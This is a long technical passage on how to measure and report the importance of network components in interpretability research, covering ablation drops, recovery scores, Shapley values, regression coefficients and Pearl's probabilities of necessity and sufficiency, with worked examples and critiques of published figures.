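Let $v(S)$ be the score when the components in a set $S$ have their clean values and all the others have replacement values. If $N$ is the set of all components, $v(N)$ is the clean score and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything replaced. The raw drop for component $i$ is

$$\text{drop}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The drop is large for components that nothing else can replace and small for those with a working backup, so it suits practical questions, such as what a model would lose if someone deleted a head. It also depends heavily on the replacement value.

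The recovery score divides the gain from restoring one component by the gap $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. It has no units, which helps when comparing models whose logits have different scales. The score is high for any component that can produce the behaviour on its own, even if several others could do the same, and zero for one that contributes only when another component is also restored.

A share of the total effect is the drop divided by the same gap. The shares of different components rarely add up to 100%. In the OR network, the drops sum to 0% of the gap and the restorations to 200%. In the AND network, these two figures are swapped.

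Trained networks can be nearly as far from adding up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference in GPT-2 Small fell when they replaced groups of heads with their values on prompts with unrelated names:

| Heads replaced | Drop | Share of the drop for all heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 26 heads of the published circuit | 4.75 | 129% |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 | 39% |
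| All 144 heads | 3.68 | 100% |

The two shares sum to 168%. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone. The effect of these heads depends on which other components are active, so even a better experiment could not measure a fixed contribution for them.

The same researchers prove that a group's drop equals the sum of its members' drops plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. For the 26 circuit heads, that is more than 67 million interaction terms. Nobody can measure them all, and single ablations give no information about them.

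The choice of formula also changes which heads look important. One name mover ranked first of 144 heads by restoration, with a gain of 2.58, but 12th by removal, with a drop of 0.29. The nine heads that detect or track the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but eight of them ranked below 26th by restoration.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a network, imagine starting with every component replaced and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment of its own restoration:

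$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of components. In the OR network, whichever component comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. In the AND network, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each component comes first in half of the orderings, so its Shapley value is ½ in both networks, and the two values sum to 1 as they should.

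With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the drop and the gain from restoration. The worked example fits this case if we treat the rest of the network as the second component and assume the ablation used the head's corrupted value. The head's value is then (0.6 + 3)/2 = 1.8, or 30% of the gap. The value for the rest of the network is (3 + 5.4)/2 = 4.2, and the two sum to 6. The same calculation for the groups in the table above gives about 3.5 for the circuit and 0.2 for the other heads, which sum to 3.7.

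Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. A component that never changes the score gets 0, and two components that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If a researcher adds two scores, their values add as well, so a component's value for the average score over prompts is the average of its values for each prompt. The Shapley value is the only division of the total with all these properties.

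Each toy component has a Shapley value of ½ in both networks, even though switching the behaviour off requires removing only one component in the AND network but both in the OR network. The interaction term does distinguish the networks, since it is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. A Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention will do unless it is reported with some measure of interaction, or at least with the separate drop and gain.

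The Shapley value can reveal relevance that single-component experiments miss. In a third toy network, the output is 1 whenever at least two of three components work. Removing any one component changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one to a fully corrupted network. Both experiments therefore give each component 0, although the three together produce the whole behaviour. The Shapley value gives each component ⅓.

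### Shapley values for neurons

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made the calculation practical for large networks. Ghorbani and Zou studied image classifiers, including Inception-v3, which has 17,216 convolutional filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image). They removed filters by mean ablation and did not retrain the network.

An exact calculation would need the score of every possible set of filters, so the paper uses sampling. Each round removes the filters one by one in a random order and records how much each removal lowers the network's performance. To save time, a round stops measuring once performance has collapsed, and later rounds measure only the filters that might still belong in the top 100. On a smaller classifier, measuring only those filters cut the number of samples by about a factor of ten, and the resulting values agreed closely with those from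 plain sampling (rank correlation 0.988).

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their value for recognising a single class, such as zebras or carousels. Removing the top filters in these rankings hurt recognition of the class more than removing the top filters as ranked by single ablations.

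These tests are good evidence that the ranking finds filters that matter jointly, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the filters' Shapley values. Removing the top 20 filters eliminates 66 of the 74 percentage points of accuracy, but that doesn't mean their Shapley values sum to 66 points. In a network that fails when any of several parts fails, there could be many different sets of filters whose removal would eliminate most of the accuracy.

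A component can also have a negative value, which means it makes the score worse. In a classifier that guessed gender from faces, removing the filters whose values were most negative on a balanced test set raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

Training affects Shapley values too. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second copy of the face classifier with dropout. Its values were closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of its top filters better. A small Shapley value can therefore mean that a component does little, or that it shares the credit with many others.

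The average also includes many networks that nobody would run. A component is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so about half of the measurements come from networks with more than half of the other components removed. If performance collapses once a tenth of the filters are removed, about nine in ten of the changes recorded for any filter are close to zero. The filter's Shapley value is then mostly its average effect in networks missing less than a tenth of their filters, divided by about ten.

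Later work reduces the computation by using fewer players or fewer interactions. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one attention head's importance among its three inputs: the query and the key, which determine the positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. With these inputs as the three players, there are only eight combinations to score, so the division can be exact.

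*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps thousands of possible combinations manageable by dropping all interactions among three or more heads:

$$\phi_i \approx \Delta(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \Delta(\{i,j\})$$

$\Delta(\{i\})$ is what head $i$ contributes alone, and $\Delta(\{i,j\})$ is the extra contribution of the pair. The shortcut is exact for the two-component networks but fails for the two-out-of-three network, where each component contributes 0 alone and each pair adds 1. It gives every component in that network a value of 1 instead of ⅓. The paper computes its terms from the entropy of attention patterns in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, not from ablations, so its values measure how varied and how correlated the heads' attention is, not how much a behaviour depends on the heads.

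### Coefficients fitted to random ablations

Instead of dividing up the score by a rule, a researcher can ablate many random sets of components and fit the additive formula that best predicts the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this component attribution. For one input, they approximate the score after ablating a set $C'$ by

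$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Least squares gives the constant $b$ and the coefficients $w_i$. Each $w_i$ estimates how much component $i$ adds to the score when a typical random set of other components is missing.

That last condition matters in the toy networks. Suppose we remove each component independently with probability $p$. In the OR network, the score is always 1 with component A in place. Without A, it is 1 only if B remains, which has probability $1-p$, so A's coefficient is $1-(1-p) = p$. In the AND network, the same reasoning gives $1-p$. When $p$ is ½, both coefficients are ½, the same as the Shapley value. When $p$ is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1 in the OR network and 0.9 in the AND network, close to the drops of 0 and 1 from removing A alone. Ablating few components therefore roughly measures the effect of removing A from the intact network, while ablating most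 of them roughly measures the effect of restoring A to a corrupted one.

| Measure | Each component, OR | Sum, OR | Each component, AND | Sum, AND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw drop, or its share of the total effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recovery score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Coefficient, $p = 0.5$ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Coefficient, $p = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

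Coefficients and Shapley values don't agree in general, even at $p = 0.5$. In the two-out-of-three network each coefficient is ½, so the three sum to 1.5.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on three image classifiers. They zeroed the weights of random sets of components and measured the margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong one. They then predicted the margins for new random sets and correlated the predictions with the measured margins. For comparison, they made the same predictions by adding up the effects of ablating each component alone.

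| Model | Components | Random ablations | Share removed | Correlation, fitted coefficients | Correlation, single ablations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The fitted coefficients predict clearly better than the single ablations, although they need more runs. More runs wouldn't have helped the single ablations, since each is already exact for its image. Single ablations do worse here because they measure each component's effect in an otherwise intact network, while the test removes hundreds or thousands of components at once.

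A correlation of 0.65 to 0.76 means that an additive formula explains roughly half the variance, and the rest comes from interactions and estimation error. The correlation also falls when the test removes a different share of the network than was removed for fitting. For the ResNet-50, it was 0.65 at the 5% used for fitting and 0.48 at 10%. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. These results support using the coefficients to rank components or choose which to edit more than they support reading any one coefficient as an exact size.

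### Do one or two neurons carry half of a verdict?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that the one or two verdict neurons in each of its four models account for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues scored each pair of matched statements by adding the logit margin of "true" over "false" on the true statement to the margin of "false" over "true" on the false one. They then replaced each neuron's value with its value on the partner statement, measured the new score, and divided the drop by the original score.

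This is a dose of −1, which reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it. The drop therefore includes both the loss of the original signal and the harm from the reversed signal.

When the drop is stated as a percentage of the clean score, a neuron that accounted for the entire verdict would score 200%. Swapping every component in Llama-3-8B, instead of just the one neuron, would make the model process the partner statement, so a score of 7.78 would become −7.78. That is a drop of 15.56, or twice the clean score. The one neuron's 52.7% is about a quarter of that drop.

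| Model | Neurons | Clean score | Score after the swap | Reported share | Share of the full swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% | 28.3% |

The shares in the last column add up. Swapping everything in Llama *except* the neuron is the same as processing the partner statement with the neuron's value swapped, so it takes the score from 7.78 to −3.67, a drop of 11.45. This and the neuron's 4.11 sum to exactly 15.56, the drop from swapping everything. Exchanging the two statements reverses the sign of the score, so any interaction between the neuron and the rest of the network on one statement cancels against the interaction on the other. The neuron's share is therefore the same whether it is calculated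 by removal, by restoration or as a Shapley value with two players.

Removing the signal, without inserting the opposite one, clearly lowers the score by about half as much as the paper's headline figure suggests. Removal here means setting the neuron halfway between its values on the two statements. If the score changes in a straight line between the clean run and the full swap, removal causes half the drop, which is 26% to 28% of the clean score. The real response bends slightly. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the neuron twice as far as the swap, Llama's score fell by a further 5.1, compared with 4.1 for the swap itself. A curve through the clean run, the swap and the double push gives a removal share of 25% to 26% in all four models. This estimate is rough because the double push takes the neuron outside its natural range.

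A quarter of the verdict is still a lot for one or two neurons. But the average score stays positive in all four models after the full swap, so the rest of the network still outweighs those neurons. The headline's "more than half" describes this badly, because a reader is likely to take it to mean the opposite.

The effects of the other components also need not add up to the rest of the 100%. On the same scale, one late neuron in Mistral-7B has an effect of −4.0, or −35% of the clean score, because swapping it makes the verdict stronger. When some effects are negative, the positive ones can sum to well over 100%.

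*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the effect of a patch on the name-completion task as the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the two names. A decrease of 100% leaves the names equally probable, and a complete reversal of the difference is a decrease of about 200%.

### Logits, probabilities and flipped answers

The choice of score can change a component's measured size as much as the choice of formula can. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the worked example, removing the head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.4, and restoring it raises the difference from −3 to 0. If we consider only the two names, removal lowers the probability of "Mary" from 95% to 92%, and restoration raises it from 5% to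 50%. The effect of restoration is 5 times that of removal in logits and nearly 13 times in probability.

Measuring effects as probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose one patch moves the logit difference from −3 to −1 and another moves it from −3 to −5. Both shift it by 2, but the first raises the probability of "Mary" by 22 percentage points, while the second lowers it by only 4, because it started below 5%. Zhang and Nanda give a similar argument for preferring logit differences when searching for components.

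They also found that the choice of score can reverse a ranking. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, and compared the effect at the last token of the subject with the effect at other positions. With noise as the corruption, the last subject token mattered more than those positions by probability (a ratio of 1.74) but less by logit difference (0.77). With swapped tokens, it mattered more under both scores, by a factor of 4.33 under one and 1.22 under the other.

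Counting flipped answers misses effects too small to flip an answer, and it can also exaggerate the difference between two similar effects. A patch that removed 90% of the logit difference on every prompt would flip no answers, while one that removed 110% would flip them all. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports both the fractional decrease in logit difference and the share of predictions that flipped, and treats the decrease as the better measure of how well a patch worked. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend continuous scores for finding components, but they consider accuracy a good choice for confirming a claim, because people often care about whether the model gets the answer right.

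A logit difference suits comparisons between components, while probability or accuracy suits claims about what a user would notice. Problems arise when a researcher measures one of these scores but describes the result as another.

Scores also differ in their standard of comparison. Li and Janson measure how far the ablated model's output moves from the *full model's* output, and note that many researchers measure its distance from the right answers instead. If a head makes the model wrong more often, removing it improves the score against the right answers but counts as a loss against the full model's output, because the model no longer behaves as it did. The full model's output is the better standard for explaining a behaviour, and the right answers are better for deciding what to prune.

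### Small gaps and mixed signs

Recovery scores and shares become unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small, much like the circuit scores that exceeded 10,000% on some prompts. Suppose patching a head raises the score by 3 on a prompt with a gap of 6, and by 0.3 on a prompt with a gap of 0.1. The recoveries are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75, so the head appears to restore much more than the full behaviour. Dividing the average gain by the average gap instead gives 1.65/3.05 = 0.54.

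*A Implies B* (2024), which looks for circuits that solve small logic problems, uses the safer method. It scales the logit difference using clean and altered values averaged over all its prompts, usually 60, to keep the scores between about 0 and 1. This gives prompts with large gaps more influence, so it measures something slightly different from the average of the ratios. Researchers can also exclude prompts on which the corruption barely changes the score. This is reasonable if they set the threshold beforehand and report how many prompts it removed, since the result then applies only to the prompts that remain.

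Positive and negative effects also cancel in an average. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0, the same as a head that does nothing. Its average absolute effect is 2. This measure works well with a fixed replacement value, because the effect on each prompt is exact. With resampled values, the choice of donor adds random variation that can inflate the average absolute effect, so the researcher should average each prompt's effect over donors before taking the absolute value.

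The sign of an effect can change with the state of the network as well as with the prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. Because no single signed number describes this head, reporting its effect in both states is far more informative than averaging the two, and it takes only a few extra runs.

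### What a reported size must state

Besides the inputs, the score and the replacement value, someone who reads "this head accounts for 30% of the behaviour" needs to know:

- whether the experiment removed the component, restored it or inserted an opposing signal;
- the state of the other components, including whether later ones could respond to the change or were held at fixed values;
- both numbers in any ratio, and whether the average came before or after the division;
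- for a Shapley value or a fitted coefficient, the set of components that share the credit and the share of them removed at a time;
- how much the effect varies between prompts and how often its sign changes, along with the uncertainty of the average.

For the head in the worked example, a report might read: "On 500 sentence pairs that differ only in the repeated name, the average logit difference was 3 in the clean runs and −3 in the corrupted runs. Writing the head's corrupted output into the clean runs lowered the average to 2.4. Writing its clean output into the corrupted runs raised the average to 0. Later components were not held fixed in either case." Readers can work out the 10%, the 50% or the 30% from these four scores.

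## Stating relevance as a probability

Researchers attach probabilities to components in at least four senses:

- **A share of inputs:** the head makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer on 30% of the prompts.
- **A confidence level:** a 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.
- **A selection frequency:** a search method picks the head in 30% of its runs on resampled prompts.
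- **A degree of belief:** a researcher gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that the head copies names.

The four can differ widely for the same head. A head might be found in every run of a search, and a researcher might be almost certain what it does, even though the network's answer depends on it for only 3% of prompts. Only the share of inputs measures how often the answer depends on the head, and Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation define that share precisely.

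### Necessity and sufficiency as shares of prompts

Pearl defined three probabilities for a cause and an outcome that each either happen or don't. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out what data can establish about them. Here the cause is that the head works normally instead of being ablated, and the outcome is that the model answers correctly. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the intact model is right on a prompt and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Y_0$ be the same for the ablated model. Then

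$$\text{PN} = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid Y_0 = 0), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(Y_1 = 1,\ Y_0 = 0)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of the intact model's right answers that the ablation makes wrong. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of the ablated model's wrong answers that are right with the head intact. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts that the model gets right with the head and wrong without it. Tian and Pearl's definitions also condition on whether the cause was present. That condition is unnecessary here because the experimenter runs every prompt both with and without the head.

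Suppose a researcher tests an intact model on 100 prompts and it answers 90 correctly. After the ablation, it gets 27 of those 90 wrong and 2 of the other 10 right, so accuracy falls by 25 points, from 90% to 65%.

| | Ablated model right | Ablated model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Intact model wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

PN is 27/90 = 0.30, PS is 27/35 = 0.77 and PNS is 27/100 = 0.27. All three count the same 27 prompts in the numerator and differ only in the denominator. The PS means that the ablation accounts for 27 of the ablated model's 35 errors. The other 8 would have happened without it.

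"Sufficiency" has a narrower meaning here than in restoration experiments. The rest of the network processes the clean prompt in both runs, so a PS of 0.77 doesn't show that restoring the head would correct the output of a corrupted run. A restoration experiment compares two corrupted runs, one with the head restored, and its three probabilities are calculated from a separate table.

### Bounds from the two accuracies

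A reader who knows only that accuracy fell from 90% to 65% can't fill in the four cells of the table. Tian and Pearl prove that the two success rates still limit PNS:

$$\max(0,\ a_1 - a_0) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min(a_1,\ 1 - a_0)$$

With $a_1 = 0.90$ for the intact model and $a_0 = 0.65$ for the ablated one, PNS lies between 0.25 and 0.35. At the lower end, out of every 100 answers, the ablation makes 25 right answers wrong and corrects none of the wrong ones. At the upper end, it makes 35 right answers wrong and corrects all 10 of the intact model's errors. Dividing these bounds by $a_1 = 0.90$ puts PN between 0.28 and 0.39, and dividing them by $1 - a_0 = 0.35$ puts PS between 0.71 and 1. Narrowing the bounds requires more data or more assumptions.

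Epidemiologists and courts need such bounds because they see each person either exposed to a risk or unexposed, but not both. For example, a court may ask whether a claimant's disease would probably not have occurred without the exposure. Courts have often required that the exposure at least double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) above 0.5.

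An interpretability researcher who keeps both answers for each prompt can calculate PNS directly by counting. This needs no extra runs, since the two accuracies come from the same ones. Publishing only the accuracies can discard a lot of information. If both were 50%, for example, PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

### When PNS equals the drop in accuracy

The drop in accuracy is the share of prompts that the ablation breaks minus the share that it fixes. In the example, the drop is 0.27 − 0.02 = 0.25. PNS therefore equals the drop only if the ablation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

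We have little reason to expect monotonicity in a network, since some heads make the right answer less likely and removing them can help. In the example, assuming monotonicity changes the PN only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28. But the error can be larger. If ablating a head breaks 10 answers out of 100 and fixes 10 others, accuracy stays the same even though the head makes a difference on 20 prompts.

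Discarding every prompt that the intact model gets wrong can make monotonicity seem to hold, because the ablation can only break answers on the 90 prompts that remain. PN, PNS and the drop in accuracy all become 0.30, and PS becomes 1 as long as the ablation breaks at least one answer. The restriction is reasonable for measuring PN, but it removes all the evidence about answers that the ablation might have fixed.

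### Counterfactuals about a single prompt

Each of the 27 prompts supports the claim that the model would have been wrong on that prompt without the head. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable and argue that patching alone can't establish them.

Their argument rests on Pearl's three-step recipe for counterfactuals, which they apply to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Suppose someone asks what the model would have answered if its fifth layer had taken the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". The recipe has these steps:

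1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden conditions behind the original run.
2. **Action:** change the fifth layer's values.
3. **Prediction:** compute the output with the hidden conditions unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues say that patching carries out only the second step, because the other two require a structural causal model.

A deterministic network is such a model, and its only outside condition is the prompt. The researcher knows the prompt, so the abduction step requires no inference. The prediction step is running the later layers on the patched values. The researcher can therefore answer the Eiffel Tower question with one more run, and the objection fails for questions of this kind.

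Joshi and colleagues are right that the question has to specify what stays fixed, such as whether later heads can respond to the ablation. Both versions are computable, but their answers can differ. Other questions about a single prompt need more than a second run:

| Would the model still have said "Mary"... | What it takes to answer |
| --- | --- |
| if this head had output its average? | One more run |
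| if, in addition, later heads had kept their original outputs? | One more run with those outputs held fixed |
| if the model hadn't noticed the repeated name? | A decision about which activations count as "not noticing", then a run |
| if it had been trained without this head? | New training, whose result may depend on chance |

"If the model hadn't noticed" is ambiguous even when one neuron clearly performs the detection. A researcher could set the neuron's activation to zero, or could change the input until the neuron stops activating. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, takes the second approach because setting activations to zero can produce states that no input would produce. Bleher changes the input to gradually suppress chosen neurons and records which other neurons change.

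Moving the input keeps every state natural, but it also changes everything else that depends on the input. Bleher tested the method on a small hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants. The links that needed the least suppression ran in both directions between the second-layer neuron for a quadrant and two first-layer neurons that feed it. A second-layer neuron can't affect a first-layer one in this network, so the backward links must come from their shared dependence on the input. The method therefore shows which neurons would have differed together, but a researcher still has to change a neuron itself to find its effect on another.

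### What random decoding changes

Chat systems often draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next, even with no ablation. If the answer changes on a single run with the ablation, that doesn't show that the ablation caused the change.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the two sources of change. They add a random number from a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values) to each token's logit and output the token with the highest total. This samples tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, and the text is fixed once the random numbers are fixed. A researcher can save the numbers, intervene on the model and generate text again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this method to student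 writing, changing the target score in the prompt and reusing the random numbers so that the new text stays similar to the original. If nobody saved the numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues sample values that could have produced the observed text, which gives a distribution of counterfactual texts instead of one.

However, the answer depends on how the randomness enters. Suppose that, on one prompt with two possible answers, the intact model is right with probability 0.90 and the ablated model with probability 0.65. The probability of being right with the head and wrong without it depends on how the two runs share their random numbers:

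| Random numbers in the two runs | Right with the head, wrong without |
| --- | --- |
| The same number, with low values giving the right answer in both | 0.25 |
| Two independent numbers | 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315 |
| The same number, with low values giving the right answer in the intact run and high values in the ablated run | 0.35 |

Gumbel noise gives 0.25 in this two-answer case. All three arrangements produce right answers at the same rates, 90% and 65%, so counting outputs can't show which arrangement is correct. Tian and Pearl's bounds allow any value from 0.25 to 0.35, here for a single prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is one of several natural choices, and defend it by pointing to its long use in models of human decisions.

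Rerunning the system's own software with the same random seed gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the software lists the tokens. It is usually better to report how the ablation changes the probability of the right answer on each prompt. That change, here from 0.90 to 0.65, doesn't depend on a random draw.

The alternative is greedy decoding, which always outputs the token with the highest logit. It removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum, and that order can depend on which other prompts are processed in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the output when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical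 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs can vary between runs because of numerical precision. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3-8B produced different text from token 58 onwards when run in a batch of eight identical prompts instead of alone. Outputs from larger batches matched the original, so the test shows that such changes happen but not how often.

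For a one-token answer with a clear margin, rounding hardly matters. For long answers, the researcher should keep the batches the same and run the intact model twice. If 1% of answers change between two intact runs, a PNS of 0.01 is no evidence that the head matters.

### Necessity and sufficiency rates in a vision-language model

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, report rates of this kind for models that process both images and text. In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B sees a national flag and has to name the country's capital. The researchers started with 50 flags and kept those for which the model was right with the flag and wrong with a plain grey image. The component is the part of the model's activations that lies along a chosen set of directions, which they associate with either the country or the capital. They calculate three rates:

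- **Necessity rate:** the share of flags for which the answer becomes wrong when the component takes its grey-image value in the flag run.
- **Sufficiency rate:** the share for which the answer becomes right when the component takes its flag value in the grey-image run.
- **Joint rate:** the share that passes both tests.

With the largest set of country directions, the sufficiency rate was about 85% and the joint rate 15%. So the component was necessary in the flag run for only about 18% of the answers it could restore (0.15/0.85). The necessity rate must lie between 15% and 30%, because it includes the joint 15% and at most the 15% of flags that failed the sufficiency test. There were at most 50 flags, so the joint rate of 15% is no more than seven or eight of them.

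Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answers, as in the OR network. Another possibility is that the replacement left some of the signal in, because it changed only the chosen directions and others in the same activations could still carry information about the country. The choice of directions affected the results. When the researchers used only directions for words naming the country, the necessity rate was close to zero and the component rarely restored the answer. With directions associated with the capital itself, the necessity rate was higher for every set they tried, and the larger sets restored nearly every answer.

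Huang and Wang measure the sufficiency rate in a separate experiment, in which the rest of the model processes a grey image, so it differs from the PS of the ablation. That PS would be 1 by construction, because they kept only flags that the intact model got right. Their joint rate combines results from two backgrounds, whereas Pearl's PNS compares two runs that differ only in the component. Huang and Wang's combination is more informative for deciding both whether a component can supply an answer and whether the model needs it.

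They repeated the tests on nine models from three families. In every family, the necessity rate fell as the models got larger. The sufficiency rate rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek families but fell in Qwen. They used the same limit of 25 directions per concept for every model, and 25 directions cover a smaller part of a wider model's activations. The set of eligible flags can also differ between models, because it depends on which flags each model gets right. For both reasons, the falling necessity rate doesn't establish that larger models have more redundancy.

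### Earlier uses for input features

Researchers used these probabilities for input features before Huang and Wang applied similar tests to activations. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) used them to explain individual decisions, such as a rejected loan application. Its definitions differ from Pearl's. The sufficiency of a condition is the probability of the outcome when the condition holds, and its necessity is the probability that the condition held when the outcome occurred. The paper compares these to the precision and recall of a classifier.

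The two sets of definitions give different values on the 100-prompt table. For Watson and colleagues' definitions, we pool the 100 intact runs with the 100 ablated runs and take the condition to be that the head is intact. Sufficiency is then 90/100 = 0.90, and necessity is 90/155 = 0.58, because 90 of the 155 right answers come from intact runs. Pearl's PS is 0.77 and his PN is 0.30. For a head that never changes an answer, PS and PN are both 0, while Watson and colleagues' definitions give a sufficiency of 0.90 and a necessity of 0.50. Their sufficiency and necessity are precision and recall, which describe how well the condition predicts the outcome, so a reader has to compare them with their values for an irrelevant head.

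*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses PNS to score input features. Its example is a classifier that outputs "true" when $x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 1 and ignores $x_3$. On the input (1, 1, 1), setting any combination of features to zero leaves the answer at "false", so an ordinary test gives both $x_1$ and $x_3$ a score of 0. The paper's method also perturbs other inputs that share the feature's value. Perturbing $x_1$ can change some of those answers, but perturbing $x_3$ changes none. The score for one input is therefore a proportion calculated over similar inputs, so it is closer to the 100-prompt table than to a counterfactual about one prompt.

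Two other studies apply the idea to language models without examining their internals. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, tested whether a model's answers reproduce the true PN and PS of a fact in a problem. For whole numbers up to 400, being divisible by 3 has a PN of 1 for being divisible by 6, because every multiple of 6 is divisible by 3. Its PS is about 0.5, because only half of the numbers that aren't multiples of 3 are even. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. These numbers describe how well the model reasons about divisibility, but they don't show which parts of the network do the reasoning.

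Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, took questions that models answered correctly and measured how often the answer changed when they altered the question's meaning. They then subtracted how often it changed when they altered only the wording, because some answers change under almost any edit. A plain PN for a component lacks this correction, so it also counts answers that almost any disturbance would have changed.

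Recent papers still use "necessity" and "sufficiency" in several ways. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions about time series, defines necessity only over cases where the chosen parts of the input are enough to preserve the prediction. By that definition, the necessity of the country directions in the flag experiment would be the 18% calculated above. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), the necessity of a set of heads is the share of the score margin that ablating them removes. A necessity of 0.3 then means that the margin shrinks by 30%, possibly without changing any answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both words only as names for its two tests, and warns that successful patching doesn't prove that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

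### Cut-offs, replacement values and input sets

PN, PS and PNS need a yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Counting answers as right or wrong sets the cut-off at a logit difference of zero, so the drop from 3 to 2.4 in the worked example wouldn't count as a change in outcome.

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by exactly 0.6 on every prompt. If the clean differences are spread evenly between 0 and 6, the ablation makes 10% of the correct answers wrong. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 2, it makes 30% wrong, and if they all lie between 2 and 6, it makes none wrong. The head has the same effect on the logit difference in all three cases, but its PN ranges from 0 to 0.30 because the prompts differ in difficulty. A PN of 0.30 could also come from an ablation that reverses 27 close decisions or from one that reverses 27 confident ones.

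Watson and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no outcome loses information, but argue that people often want an explanation relative to a threshold. For example, a loan applicant mostly wants to know why their credit score fell below 700. This is a good reason to use a cut-off that matters in practice, such as whether the model refuses a request. The argument is less persuasive when the aim is to find components, because continuous scores work better for that.

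Statisticians have extended the three probabilities to outcomes with more than two values. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of values. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) shows that monotonicity is no longer enough to determine PN when the outcome has several ordered levels. A researcher who has both runs for every prompt needs neither result and can plot the share of prompts on which the score falls by more than $c$, for every value of $c$.

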